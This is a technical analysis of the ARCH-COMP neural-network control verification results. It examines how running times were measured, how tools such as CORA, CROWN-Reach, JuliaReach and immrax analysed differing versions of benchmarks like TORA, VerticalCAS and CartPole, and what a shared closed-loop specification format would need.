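When the script simulated the second controller, the same function took 0.06 seconds instead of 4.8. The difference is probably due to just-in-time compilation, although the printed output lists compilation as 0.00% of the 4.8 seconds. Julia translates a function into machine code when a program first calls it with a given type of input, and reuses that code until the program ends, so later calls are faster. A warm-up over two control periods instead of fifty triggers most of the compilation in little time, because every period uses the same code. JuliaReach's scripts for the unicycle and quadrotor benchmarks both have this short warm-up.

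JAX, the Python library behind immrax, works similarly. It runs a function once with placeholders instead of numbers, records the operations, and compiles the record for inputs of that shape. Later calls with the same shape skip these steps, but a call with a different number of boxes may trigger a new compilation. JAX can also return control to the program before a calculation has finished, so a timer that doesn't wait for the result stops too early.

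Whether the running time should include compilation depends on the use. An engineer who checks one controller once has to wait for compilation. Someone who trains a controller to be easy to verify may repeat the analysis thousands of times but compile only once. immrax supports this kind of training, so its time after compilation is useful, but a table should ideally give the times with and without compilation.

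### What the other tools' times include

Any fixed overhead included in a tool's reported times can be no longer than the shortest of them. In 2026 the shortest times were 0.032 seconds for CORA, 0.030 for CROWN-Reach, 0.028 for immrax and, on two instances, 0.0003 for JuliaReach. MATLAB usually takes several seconds to start, and loading a large Python library can take a second or more, so these times almost certainly leave out program start and, for CORA, MATLAB's licence check. immrax's time for the single pendulum in 2025 was 0.005 seconds, which can include almost no compilation.

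Measured running times still seem to include some one-off overhead. In VerticalCAS, a set of networks advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the instances differ in the aircraft's initial climb rate and in how the pilot responds. JuliaReach verified the first instance in its table in 0.022 seconds and the next in 0.001. CORA took 0.215 and 0.129 seconds for the same two, and NNV took 5.4 and 3.6 seconds in 2025 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). JuliaReach's factor of 20 looks more like overhead from a first call, though the second instance might simply be easier. NNV needed at least 3.4 seconds even for the instances that it falsified, so its times may also include a fixed overhead of a few seconds.

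Running times also differ in whether they include the search for a counterexample. For the double pendulum controller that violates its specification, JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds and CORA took 5.6. CORA's time covers its usual random simulations and set-based check. JuliaReach also uses a set-based check, but it started from a point its developers had chosen, the highest value in each dimension, from which a violation occurs within 18 control periods. Its 0.4 seconds therefore measure how quickly it confirms a known violation and exclude the time its developers spent finding that point, which is not reported.

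Splitting creates the same problem for proofs. The unicycle script fixes the split at 3 × 1 × 7 × 1 boxes, so the measured time covers the analysis of 21 boxes but not the search for a split that works. CORA verified the harder of two controllers in a robot navigation benchmark by splitting recursively, dividing a set further where the analysis was too imprecise. Its running time of 412 seconds probably includes failed attempts on boxes that were still too large. A user with a new controller would also have to search for a split, by hand or with the tool.

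### Elapsed time and processor time

Wall-clock time is the time between a program's start and finish. CPU time is the processor time summed over all cores, so a program that keeps 64 cores busy for ten seconds uses 640 seconds of CPU time. The ARCH-COMP tables label their column only "Time". JuliaReach's timing function measures wall-clock time, and the other tools probably report wall-clock time too.

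For a program that runs on one core, wall-clock time and CPU time are nearly equal. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach took 66 seconds to analyse 240 TORA boxes. The tool still analysed the boxes one after another in 2026, so its CPU time was also roughly 66 seconds. Analysing them in parallel would shorten only the wall-clock time.

CROWN-Reach splits the initial set into subsets and processes them in parallel. It verified the quadrotor using 1,024 subsets, which took 3,466 seconds of wall-clock time, about 104 times as long as CORA's 33 seconds. The published figures don't show how many cores either tool used, but if CROWN-Reach kept all 64 cores busy and CORA used one, CROWN-Reach used about 62 hours of CPU time, more than 6,600 times as much as CORA.

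On the navigation benchmark, ranking the tools by CPU time instead of elapsed time could reverse their order. CROWN-Reach verified the harder controller in 135 seconds with 640 subsets, while CORA took 412 seconds. If CROWN-Reach kept only four cores busy throughout and CORA ran on a single core, CROWN-Reach used more CPU time, 539 seconds compared with 412.

Wall-clock time measures how long a user waits, while CPU time more closely reflects the amount of computation. Comparisons should report both, along with the number of cores. CPU time leaves out work done on a graphics processor, so a tool that does most of its work there would appear to compute very little.

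### The same server a year apart

ARCH-COMP used the same server and the same 12 benchmarks in 2025 and 2026, so the two sets of results are a rough repeat measurement. The table below groups the 45 instances that CORA and CROWN-Reach each attempted in both years by their 2025 running time. It omits JuliaReach because its developers had rewritten some of its libraries. The median is calculated from the size of each change in running time, regardless of whether the time rose or fell.

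| Time in 2025 | Instances | Median change | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 17 | 23% | 47% | 285% |
| 1 to 60 seconds | 22 | 9% | 26% | 151% |
| Over 60 seconds | 6 | 3.5% | 6% | 4% |

Long times were much more stable. CROWN-Reach's time for the quadrotor went from 3,485 seconds in 2025 to 3,466 in 2026, a change of half a percent, while its time for one VerticalCAS instance rose from 0.053 to 0.204 seconds. A delay of 0.15 seconds, which might come from the operating system or from reading a file, nearly quadruples the VerticalCAS time but would barely affect the quadrotor time. CORA took 0.061 seconds on the same VerticalCAS instance in both years, so it was slightly slower than CROWN-Reach in 2025 and more than three times as fast in 2026.

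Times of several seconds can also change a lot from year to year. CORA falsified the airplane benchmark in 2.7 seconds in 2025 and 6.8 in 2026. It looks for violations with random simulations, so luck may explain part of the difference. CROWN-Reach's times for two TORA controllers changed from 5.3 and 7.5 seconds to 7.1 and 5.9. Someone may have swapped the two labels in one of the years, in which case the real changes were about 11% and 6%.

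immrax's results look less like random noise. Its time for the single pendulum rose from 0.005 to 0.028 seconds, and two TORA times rose by 0.020 seconds each, as if every run had acquired the same small extra cost. On cruise control its time rose from 0.066 to 0.120 seconds. CORA's time barely changed, so immrax's lead fell from a factor of 47 to the factor of 26 that the 2026 figures give. Yet its longest run, on the navigation benchmark, became 23% faster.

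These differences don't isolate random variation, because the teams resubmitted their tools each year. New code, settings, library versions or other jobs on the server could account for any of them. Sasaki and colleagues call the times of CORA, CROWN-Reach and immrax "broadly comparable" to those of 2025, which is fair for the long runs. For times below a second, a twofold difference between tools is weak evidence that one is faster, and even a fourfold difference may not recur in another run.

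### How VNN-COMP handles start-up

VNN-COMP's organisers measure each tool's overhead, the time it needs before verification begins, by running it on trivial networks and taking the shortest time. The minimum is a sensible choice because disturbances almost always lengthen a run. In 2026 the overheads ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds. The tool with the largest overhead would have lost more than half of the 20 seconds that one benchmark allows per instance, so Ladner and colleagues used the overheads to adjust the time limits.

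The correction covers only overhead that occurs even with a trivial network. Loading a large network onto a graphics processor, or compiling code for it, takes longer than for a tiny one, and the tool's running time still includes the difference.

The overheads did not affect the scores in any other way, because the 2026 rules, like those for 2025, gave no bonus for speed. With a bonus, small errors in the correction could have changed the scores. If a tool takes 11.0 seconds in total and 10.9 of them are overhead, its corrected time is 0.1 seconds, and an error of 0.1 seconds in the overhead would double that figure or reduce it to zero. Giving equal points for every correct answer within the time limit avoids this problem but ignores real differences in speed.

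### Measuring a running time reliably

Software verification has a more rigorous practice. Dirk Beyer, Stefan Löwe and Philipp Wendler developed BenchExec, an open-source program that runs other programs under Linux and measures what they use. They explain its principles in *Reliable Benchmarking* (2019). A measurement along these lines, with repetition added, has five steps:

1. Fix the number of cores, the memory and the time limit, and give each run its own cores. Two runs that share a core, or even just memory bandwidth, slow each other down.
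2. Measure from outside the tool, and include every process that it starts. BenchExec uses a feature of the Linux kernel called control groups for this.
3. Isolate each run, so that it cannot use files left behind by an earlier one, and stop all its processes at the end.
4. Repeat the run, with different random seeds if the tool uses random numbers.
5. Report the median and the spread, with no more digits than the spread justifies.

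The second step matters for a tool like CROWN-Reach, whose installation instructions list libraries for multi-threading and for remote procedure calls (requests sent between separate programs). The tool therefore probably runs as several processes, and a timer that recorded only the main process's CPU time would miss much of the work.

The necessary information takes little space. In a log from the University of Freiburg (2024), which records a test of the software verifier ULTIMATE Automizer, the header lists the limits for each run: two cores, 8,000 MB of memory and 300 seconds. It also lists the required processor model and the number of runs in parallel, which was 14. SV-COMP, the yearly competition for software verifiers, publishes CPU times rounded to two significant digits. ARCH-COMP's tables give three decimal places, so CORA's cruise control time appears as 3.176 seconds. Times of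 this size typically change by 9% from one year to the next, so "3.2" would be precise enough.

ARCH-COMP takes some of the five steps. *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) describes how the server runs each submission in a Docker container, stores a log and archives the code with the results. This keeps the teams' software separate, but each tool's own script still runs all its instances and records the times. Neither that report nor *ARCH-COMP'25 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Ladner, 2025) mentions limits on cores or memory, or repeated runs. Teams may also revise a submission and run it again before they publish the results. This helps them fix bugs, but a team that happens to publish its fastest run will look better than one that publishes its first.

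VNN-COMP controls resources more closely, running each tool on a rented machine of known size with a time limit for every instance. Its rules do not provide for repeated runs either, but repetition matters less there because tools earn no points for speed.

ARCH-COMP could easily add most of the missing steps. Docker can already restrict a container to certain cores and a fixed amount of memory. The published 2026 times of all four tools add up to 92 minutes, of which CROWN-Reach's quadrotor proof takes 58. Running everything ten times would take about 15 hours of server time, plus start-up and compilation.

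## Whether the tools solve the same problem

Accurate running times are of little use if the tools analysed different systems. ARCH-COMP's results tables list verdicts by benchmark name, and one name can cover several mathematical problems. In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the single pendulum benchmark, but immrax falsified it. All four results may be correct, because immrax analysed a pendulum with a different kind of controller.

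### Sample-and-hold and continuous feedback

ARCH-COMP's benchmarks use sample-and-hold control, in which the command stays constant between readings. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) formally defines this as a "zero-order hold". immrax instead assumes continuous feedback, in which the network responds to the current state at every instant.

A system with one state x shows how much this can matter. The state starts at x = 1 and changes at the rate u, the controller sets u = −5x, and the specification requires that x never falls below 0.

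- With sample-and-hold and a period of 0.3 seconds, the controller reads x = 1 and commands u = −5 for the whole period. The state crosses zero after 0.2 seconds and ends the period at 1 − 5 × 0.3 = −0.5, so the system is unsafe.
- With continuous feedback, the command weakens as x shrinks. The state follows e^(−5t), which is about 0.22 after 0.3 seconds and never reaches zero, so the system is safe.

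Continuous feedback is not always safer. If the specification instead required x to be below 0.1 after 0.3 seconds, the sampled system would pass and the continuous one would fail.

The single pendulum is probably a case of this second kind. It starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright, and its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds onwards. Sasaki and colleagues report that in immrax's version, a simulation from the upper corner of the initial set is still outside the safe range at 0.5 seconds. If the controller reduces its torque as the pendulum swings back, the pendulum would reach the safe range slightly later with continuous reductions than if each stronger torque were held for another 0.05 seconds. The margin also seems small, since in 2025 NNV had to split this two-dimensional initial set into 1,400 boxes to verify the sampled version.

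Shorter periods bring the two versions closer together. In the example above, holding the command for h seconds multiplies x by 1 − 5h. Three rounds of 0.1 seconds give 0.125, and thirty rounds of 0.01 seconds give 0.215, close to the continuous value of 0.223. But most tools cannot analyse continuous feedback simply by shortening the period. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) explain that a higher control frequency usually improves control but makes verification harder, because errors accumulate over more rounds. They therefore replace the network with local linear models plus an error band, which turns the loop into differential equations.

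A proof for continuous feedback could also cover the sampled controller if it allowed for the difference between the held command and the current one. Suppose the state moves by at most d within a period, and the network's output changes by at most L times as much as its input. The two commands then differ by at most L × d, and a tool could include this difference as a disturbance. Sasaki and colleagues describe no such allowance in immrax's runs. immrax's cruise control proof therefore does not cover the sampled controller, and its 26-fold lead over CORA reflects differences in both the problem and the method.

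### An unclear verdict on attitude control

Attitude control, in which a network steers the rotation of a rigid body, is the other benchmark where the change of problem supposedly matters. The 2026 report marks immrax's result as falsified in its table but describes immrax in the text as "able to verify the benchmark". The 2025 report contains the same contradiction, and in its discussion Manzanas Lopez and colleagues add that immrax found counterexamples on both the single pendulum and attitude control.

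The text is more plausible than the table because it names the set-based method that produced the proof, and because neither report describes a violating run for attitude control, although both describe one for the single pendulum. The benchmark description also conflicts with the results, since the stated aim is to show that the specification does not hold, but CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified it. The competition publishes the submitted results and code, so rerunning immrax's script could settle which verdict it reached. Until someone corrects the report, this instance is poor evidence that continuous feedback changes the outcome.

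### Replacing the plant with discrete steps

Some tools accept only systems that move in discrete steps. For these, ARCH-COMP provides a rule called forward Euler integration, which computes the next state as the current state plus its rate of change times the step length. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, used this rule to convert the 2025 benchmarks and test a new tool, CLIPPER, against five others. They warn that performance in continuous time "does not automatically transfer". The specifications for the single pendulum and for TORA with the sigmoid and tanh controllers failed in the discrete version, although CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach had verified them in ARCH-COMP.

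For TORA, the step length explains the failure. The cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂ follow

x₁′ = x₂,  x₂′ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃

where x₃ is the angle of the rotating weight. Without the sine term, the cart would swing on its spring forever with constant amplitude √(x₁² + x₂²). An Euler step of length h multiplies this amplitude by √(1 + h²). Akinwande and colleagues use the control period of 0.5 seconds as the step, so the amplitude grows by 12% per step and would triple over the ten steps. The sine term can reduce it by at most 0.05 per step. The cart starts at an amplitude of about 0.88, and no point of the goal region lies beyond 0.92. After one step the cart is in the wrong place, and from the second step on its amplitude is at least 0.97 and keeps growing. No controller could reach the goal in this version, so the result reveals nothing about the networks.

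For the pendulum, the discretisation error is smaller but still matters. Under constant acceleration from rest, ten Euler steps cover only nine tenths of the true distance, because each step uses the velocity at its start. If the sampled pendulum enters the safe range just in time, the Euler version may well arrive too late.

The third TORA instance, with the ReLU controller, has a step of one second and requires all four states to stay between −2 and 2. Applying the Euler rule three times gives

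x₁ after three steps = 2(x₂ − x₁) + a sine contribution of at most 0.3

where x₁ and x₂ on the right are the starting values. Since x₁ starts at 0.6 or more and x₂ at −0.6 or less, the cart is at −2.1 or beyond after three steps. Every starting state therefore violates the specification, whatever the network does. Yet Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER and four other tools certified this instance. Either the programs analysed something other than the written problem, perhaps with a smaller step, or the verdicts are wrong.

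A much finer step largely avoids these errors. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) also converts ARCH-COMP problems with Euler's method, but uses a shorter step for the plant than the control period. In one version of cruise control, the plant moves in steps of 0.001 seconds while the network updates its command every 0.1 seconds, so the tool must compute a hundred plant steps per control period. With steps of 0.001 seconds, TORA's amplitude would grow by only 0.25% in five seconds.

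Akinwande and colleagues gave all six tools the same discrete-time system. CORA and immrax already had discrete modes, while CROWN-Reach needed changes to its source code. The researchers also checked the tools' settings against those used in ARCH-COMP, but those had been chosen for continuous time, and CROWN-Reach failed on cruise control and the unicycle, both of which it verifies in ARCH-COMP. The comparison is informative about discrete-time analysis, but it does not correct ARCH-COMP's results. CLIPPER solved ten instances and CORA eight, but these totals include reachable sets for specifications that fail. CLIPPER proved six specifications and CORA five.

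### When a result carries over

A result on a changed benchmark can still apply to the original. If the changed system allows every behavior that the original allows, and perhaps others, a proof carries over. If it allows only some of the original's behaviors, a counterexample carries over but a proof does not. If each system allows behaviors that the other does not, neither carries over.

| Change | Behaviour compared with the original | Does a proof carry over? | Does a counterexample carry over? |
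|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous feedback | Different | No | No |
| Euler steps | Different | No | No |
| One fixed rule for the pilot | Part of it | No | Yes |
| Constant disturbance | Part of it | No | Yes |
| Smaller initial set | Part of it | No | Yes |

In the unicycle benchmark, the equation for the car's speed contains an error w between −0.0001 and 0.0001, which the description does not require to be constant. JuliaReach treats w as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover errors that change during the drive. Even the largest w changes the speed by only 0.001 in ten seconds, but the omission could still matter because, as Sasaki and colleagues note, the car reaches its target only at the last moment and the proof requires high precision.

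### One pilot instead of all pilots

The gap is larger in VerticalCAS. Every second, the networks issue one of nine advisories, and the pilot responds with a vertical acceleration. Most advisories allow three accelerations. After "do not climb", for example, the pilot may accelerate downwards at g/3, 7g/24 or g/4, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The specification requires the two aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically after each of ten steps, whatever the pilot chooses. With three choices per step, there are up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of accelerations for each starting state.

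Because some tools cannot handle all these sequences efficiently, the organisers allow two simplifications. A tool may always choose the middle acceleration, or always the "worst" one, meaning the one that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA and CROWN-Reach report both versions, and JuliaReach reports only the middle one. Where the tools ran the same version, they agree:

| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Always middle | Always worst | Every permitted choice |
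|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Verified | Verified | Open |
| −22.5 | Verified | Falsified | Violated |
| −25.5 | Falsified | Falsified | Violated |
| −28.5 | Falsified | Falsified | Violated |

The last column follows from the other two. A pilot who always takes the worst acceleration is one of the permitted pilots, so a violation in that version also violates the full specification. At −22.5 ft/s, JuliaReach's "verified" is correct for the middle version, but the full specification is violated. A reader who sees only JuliaReach's table would conclude that the aircraft is safe from this initial climb rate.

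Even two proofs do not verify the full specification for −19.5 ft/s. The "worst" rule picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest at the next step, but the next advisory depends on where the aircraft are by then. An acceleration that keeps them farther apart now could lead the network to issue a worse advisory a second later, so the most dangerous sequence of accelerations might not bring them closest at every step. A proof of the full specification would have to cover every permitted choice, for instance by branching at each step or by treating the acceleration as an unknown value between the smallest and largest permitted ones. The second method also includes accelerations that are not permitted, so a proof would still hold for the permitted ones, but a counterexample might depend on one that no pilot may choose.

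The simplifications affect any total count of instances, because eight of CORA's 23 instances come from VerticalCAS. The results table should state which rule was used, as the instance labels "middle" and "worst" already do, and add that neither rule is the full specification.

### Smaller initial sets

A team that cannot verify a benchmark from every starting state can try a smaller initial set. This is a reasonable way to show partial progress, but the 2026 report records it in two different ways:

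| Tool and benchmark | Reduction | Share of original volume | Verdict in the table | Time in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, CartPole | 40% of each of four widths | 2.6% | Verified | 227 s |
| JuliaReach, docking | 50% of two velocity widths | 25% | Unknown | 7.5 s |
| JuliaReach, quadrotor | 1% of each of six widths | One trillionth | Unknown | 9.5 s |

CORA's reduced set has 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 of the original volume. Its table marks the benchmark's name with an asterisk, but only the text explains the reduction, so someone who counts the ticks would credit CORA with a full proof of CartPole. CROWN-Reach's table lists "unknown" for a benchmark called "Balancing", presumably the same one, and mentions no reduced set. The two results therefore do not show that CORA is better at CartPole, since nobody reports a CROWN-Reach result on CORA's smaller set.

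JuliaReach's verdicts are correct for the original benchmarks, so its convention is safer for counting proofs. But the times listed beside them are for successful proofs on the reduced sets, not for the failed attempts on the original sets. Its 9.5 seconds for the quadrotor can't be meaningfully compared with CORA's 33 seconds, because CORA verified the full set.

The share of the volume is also a poor measure of how much a team has achieved. In the docking benchmark, the spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that rises with its distance from the target. Where the spacecraft starts closest and fastest in the original initial set, its speed is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, a margin of less than 2%. JuliaReach's smaller set halves the largest starting speed to 0.198 m/s, less than half the limit. It keeps a quarter of the volume but removes the starting states closest to a violation.

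One also cannot estimate the time for a full proof by multiplying the time for one box by the number of boxes. A 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 grid of boxes the size CORA used for CartPole would cover the original set. At 227 seconds each, the 81 boxes would take about five hours, but only if the outer ones were as easy to verify as the central one. For the quadrotor, the same calculation gives a trillion boxes and some 300,000 years.

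To resolve the confusion, each benchmark could have one row with the verdict and time for the full initial set, and another with the verdict, time and exact bounds for the reduced set. Falsification does not need separate rows, because every state in the reduced set also belongs to the full set, so a violation found in one is a violation in the other. In 2025, for example, NNV used a reduced initial set to show that the airplane benchmark violates its specification.

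### Mistakes in the written specification

Some differences between tools come from deliberate simplifications, but the benchmarks' written descriptions could also produce accidental ones. ARCH-COMP distributes the plants as plain code, such as MATLAB functions, and most of the networks in ONNX, a standard file format. The specifications are in a plain text file. The written descriptions in the 2026 report contain several passages that a newcomer could implement wrongly:

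- The description of TORA gives its second and third controllers sigmoid hidden layers and a tanh output, and multiplies the output by 11. Elsewhere, the same report calls them the "sigmoid" and "ReLU/tanh" controllers. Akinwande and colleagues use 22 times the output minus 11 for the sigmoid network. The difference is large, since a sigmoid returns values between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 11 would allow only positive commands, while the other formula allows commands from −11 to 11.
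- VerticalCAS has advisories to climb or descend at 1,500 ft/s, which is faster than sound. The intended unit must be feet per minute, and 1,500 ft/min is 25 ft/s. A tool that took the text literally would never find a pilot in compliance with these advisories.
- The text for VerticalCAS explains that the time until the aircraft meet falls by one each second, but the equation adds one.
- CartPole's controller has a "latency" of 0.02 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues evidently mean the control period, but the word usually refers to a delay between measurement and command, which would be a different system.

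The returning teams presumably know what the organisers meant, because they share code and have solved these benchmarks for years. The risk is greater for new teams and for researchers who use the benchmarks outside the competition.

### A file format for closed loops

Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard format for closed-loop problems, possibly a single file that covers the connection between controller and plant, the control period and the specification. The 2025 report contains the same proposal almost word for word. The eleven-part definition that Akinwande and colleagues use for their discrete systems already lists many of the necessary fields, including the plant's equations, disturbances, time step, horizon, goal and unsafe states. The differences described above suggest what a format for the original, continuous problems would need:

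| Field | Entry for cruise control | Benchmark that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Plant equations and units | Six equations, metres and seconds | VerticalCAS |
| Time model | Continuous plant, command held for 0.1 s | Single pendulum |
| Processing of network outputs | None | TORA |
| Disturbances, and whether they may vary | None | Unicycle |
| Choices the proof must cover | None | VerticalCAS |
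| Initial set | Ranges for six variables | CartPole, quadrotor, docking |
| Condition and the times at which it applies | Safe gap throughout 0 to 5 s | Quadrotor |

The quadrotor is in the last row because its description requires the controller to bring the altitude into a goal range and keep it there within a five-second horizon, but does not specify when the altitude must reach that range.

The obvious model is VNN-LIB, the specification language of VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues explain that version 1.0 had no precisely defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) give its successor a formal grammar, numeric types and an exact mathematical meaning for every query, which they checked for consistency in the proof assistant Agda. A query can now involve several networks, several copies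 of one network, and values from hidden layers.

VNN-LIB 2.0 still cannot describe the plants in ARCH-COMP. A user can query whether some inputs satisfy a list of conditions, but those conditions can contain only constants, network variables, addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, "and" and "or". The language has no rates of change, time or control period. With some effort, a user could declare fifty copies of the cruise controller and link them with equations for Euler steps, because that plant's equations are polynomials, but this would express only an Euler approximation of the problem. TORA and the unicycle also need sines and cosines, which the language lacks. Roy and colleagues mention proposals to add network derivatives and proof certificates, but none to add plants.

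Other projects cover parts of the task. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) discusses Vehicle and CAISAR, two high-level languages for stating what a network should do, and describes physical systems with learned components as an important use. For the plant, NNV already works with HyST, which translates models of hybrid systems (those that combine continuous motion with discrete switches) between tools. A closed-loop format could probably combine a language for such plant models with ONNX files for the networks.

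### Would a strict format exclude tools?

A format that required sample-and-hold would exclude all six of immrax's current results. CORA and JuliaReach have no built-in support for VerticalCAS, which uses several networks and discrete time, so their teams wrote custom algorithms for it. If tools had to read every problem directly from a file, the competition would also lose these results until someone extended the tools. ARCH-COMP's organisers have also found it "more useful and convenient" to share plain code from which participants can extract the equations.

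A similar problem arose with VNN-LIB 2.0, because many verifiers ignore rounding and treat networks as functions of real numbers. Roy and colleagues did not want to declare all these tools non-compliant, so as a compromise they introduced a separate type, "real", which lets users explicitly permit this simplification in a query. Tools can also declare which features they support, such as accepting only queries about a single network. Adoption was quick. In 2026, every benchmark in VNN-COMP's regular track came with a version 2.0 specification, and tools used the version 1.0 file when they encountered an unknown construct.

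A closed-loop format could treat the time model in the same way. Each benchmark would have a file for sample-and-hold and, if anyone wanted it, another for continuous feedback. immrax would be listed as supporting only continuous feedback, and its results would appear under that heading. VerticalCAS could have separate files for the middle rule, the worst rule and all permitted choices. No tool would have to be excluded, and each "verified" result would refer to a specific file.

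Tools can misinterpret a shared file. According to Holzinger and Ladner, each ARCH-COMP submission contains its own scripts, so the teams encode the problems themselves. The organisers could check the encoding with a reference simulator that reads the official file and computes a few hundred runs. A sound tool's reachable sets should contain all these runs, apart from small numerical errors. If a run leaves the sets, the tool either has a bug or has analysed a different system. This test could miss some differences, since loose sets can contain the runs of several systems. However, it could have exposed the mismatch in the discrete TORA benchmark, where a single run leaves the permitted range at its third step.

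## What the benchmarks cover and what they leave out

A shared file format would ensure that every tool solves the same problem, but the outcome of a comparison would still depend on which problems the organisers choose. In 2026 CROWN-Reach proved one TORA instance 23 times as fast as JuliaReach. On another instance, with the same cart but a different controller and specification, JuliaReach was 51 times as fast.

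### The twelve benchmarks of 2026

The table below lists the 12 benchmarks that Sasaki and colleagues describe. The number of control steps is the time horizon divided by the control period. A dash marks a detail missing from the written description.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Activation | Control steps | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | ReLU | 50 | Keep a safe gap |
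| TORA, "remain" | 4 | 3 × – | ReLU | 20 | Stay inside a box |
| TORA, "reach" (two controllers) | 4 | 3 × 20 | Sigmoid; ReLU/tanh | 10 | Reach a goal |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | – | 50 | Reach a goal |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | Nine networks, 5 × 20 each | ReLU | 10 | Avoid the other aircraft |
| Single pendulum | 2 | – | – | 20 | Stay in a range from 0.5 s on |
| Double pendulum (two controllers) | 4 | – | – | 20 | Stay inside a box |
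| Airplane | 12 | – | – | 20 | Stay in a range |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | Sigmoid | 30 | Avoid an unsafe set |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | Sigmoid | 50 | Reach an altitude and stay there |
| Docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | Tanh | 40 | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance |
| Navigation (two controllers) | 4 | 2 × 64 | ReLU | 30 | Avoid an obstacle, then reach a goal |
| CartPole | 4 | – | – | 500 | Settle at the centre, upright |

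Sasaki and colleagues call these networks "fairly simple". Each has at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. VerticalCAS outputs nine advisory scores, and the other networks have at most six outputs. The docking controller has about 68,000 weights and biases. VGGNet16, an image classifier in VNN-COMP, has 138 million, about 2,000 times as many. Small networks are normal for controllers that take a few measured quantities as input. A controller that steers by camera needs a larger network, but none of the 12 benchmarks uses images.

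The upper limits also make the suite look more demanding than it is. The airplane has the most inputs and outputs, but its controller violates the specification, and JuliaReach showed this from a single starting point within seven control periods. The quadrotor is therefore the only benchmark that requires a proof with 12 state variables. Some initial sets are tiny. In attitude control, each of the six variables starts in an interval 0.01 wide, so a proof covers very little of a rotating body's possible motion. Only the unicycle has a disturbance, none of the benchmarks has measurement noise, and the longest run lasts 40 seconds.

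The suite has 15 instances, excluding VerticalCAS, for which the tools ran different versions. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all decided ten of them, so on those ten the tools can be compared only by running time. No tool decided docking or CartPole for the full initial set. The three tools' verdicts therefore differ on only three instances: the quadrotor, the less robust double pendulum controller and the standard navigation controller.

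### The faster tool changes with the instance

To ARCH-COMP's original reasons for not ranking tools, diverse problems and a new category, Johnson (2020) added the lack of shared hardware. Only the diversity remains, and it still matters a great deal. These are some of the 2026 times in seconds:

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, "remain" | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
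| TORA, "reach-tanh" | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 | 135 | no proof |
| Double pendulum, less robust | no proof | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | no proof |

Of the ten instances that all three tools decided, JuliaReach was fastest on six, CROWN-Reach on three and CORA on one.

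Splitting almost completely explains JuliaReach's results on TORA. The tool analysed 240 boxes for "remain" and one for each "reach" instance, but its time per box per control step was about the same, at 0.014 seconds for "remain" and 0.012 to 0.015 seconds for the two "reach" instances. JuliaReach's developers write that the approximation error for the ReLU controller is "hard to tame". The initial set for "remain" also has about 400 times the volume of the one for "reach", and the controller holds each command for twice as long. CROWN-Reach needed only 12 boxes, perhaps because its backward bounds on the network are tighter. Its developers do not explain why it took longer on the "reach" instances than on "remain".

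The TORA instances differ in controller, initial set, control period, horizon and specification. Any of these could have contributed to this reversal, so it doesn't show that JuliaReach is good at sigmoid networks and bad at ReLU networks.

On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 boxes, while CORA's team mentions no splitting. CORA's curved sets and automatic refinement seem precise enough to handle the whole set at once. The quadrotor starts with six uncertain variables, and halving the range of each just once would produce 64 boxes. In the navigation benchmark, only the robot's two position coordinates are uncertain at the start, so splitting takes much less computation. CROWN-Reach proved the standard controller safe there with 640 boxes, in a third of the time CORA took.

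Precise sets may be more useful when many variables are uncertain, and splitting when few are. The double pendulum doesn't quite fit this pattern, because it has four uncertain variables and CORA failed on it while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach succeeded by splitting. However, CORA stopped after six seconds and might have succeeded with more boxes. In any case, the mix of benchmarks affects which tool looks best. Three more benchmarks like the quadrotor would favour CORA, for example, whereas three like the standard navigation controller would favour CROWN-Reach.

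### What makes an instance hard

Network size does not reliably predict how difficult a benchmark is. Two tools have solved the quadrotor benchmark, which has 12 state variables, but CartPole, which has four, remains unsolved.

CartPole leaves little room for error. The cart's position and the pole's angle start within 0.1 of zero, and from 8 to 10 seconds both of them and the pole's angular velocity must stay within 0.001 of zero. If a single variable shrinks by 1.5% in each of the 400 control steps before the eight-second mark, a deviation of 0.1 shrinks to 0.00024. If a tool also adds an error e at every step, the errors add up to about 67e, even though each one shrinks over time. The remaining deviation plus these errors stays below 0.001 only if e is below roughly 0.00001, a ten-thousandth of the initial deviation.

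The tools probably fail because of the combination of a wide initial set, many steps and a narrow target. The number of steps alone cannot explain the failures, since CORA's proof for a smaller initial set also ran through all 500 steps.

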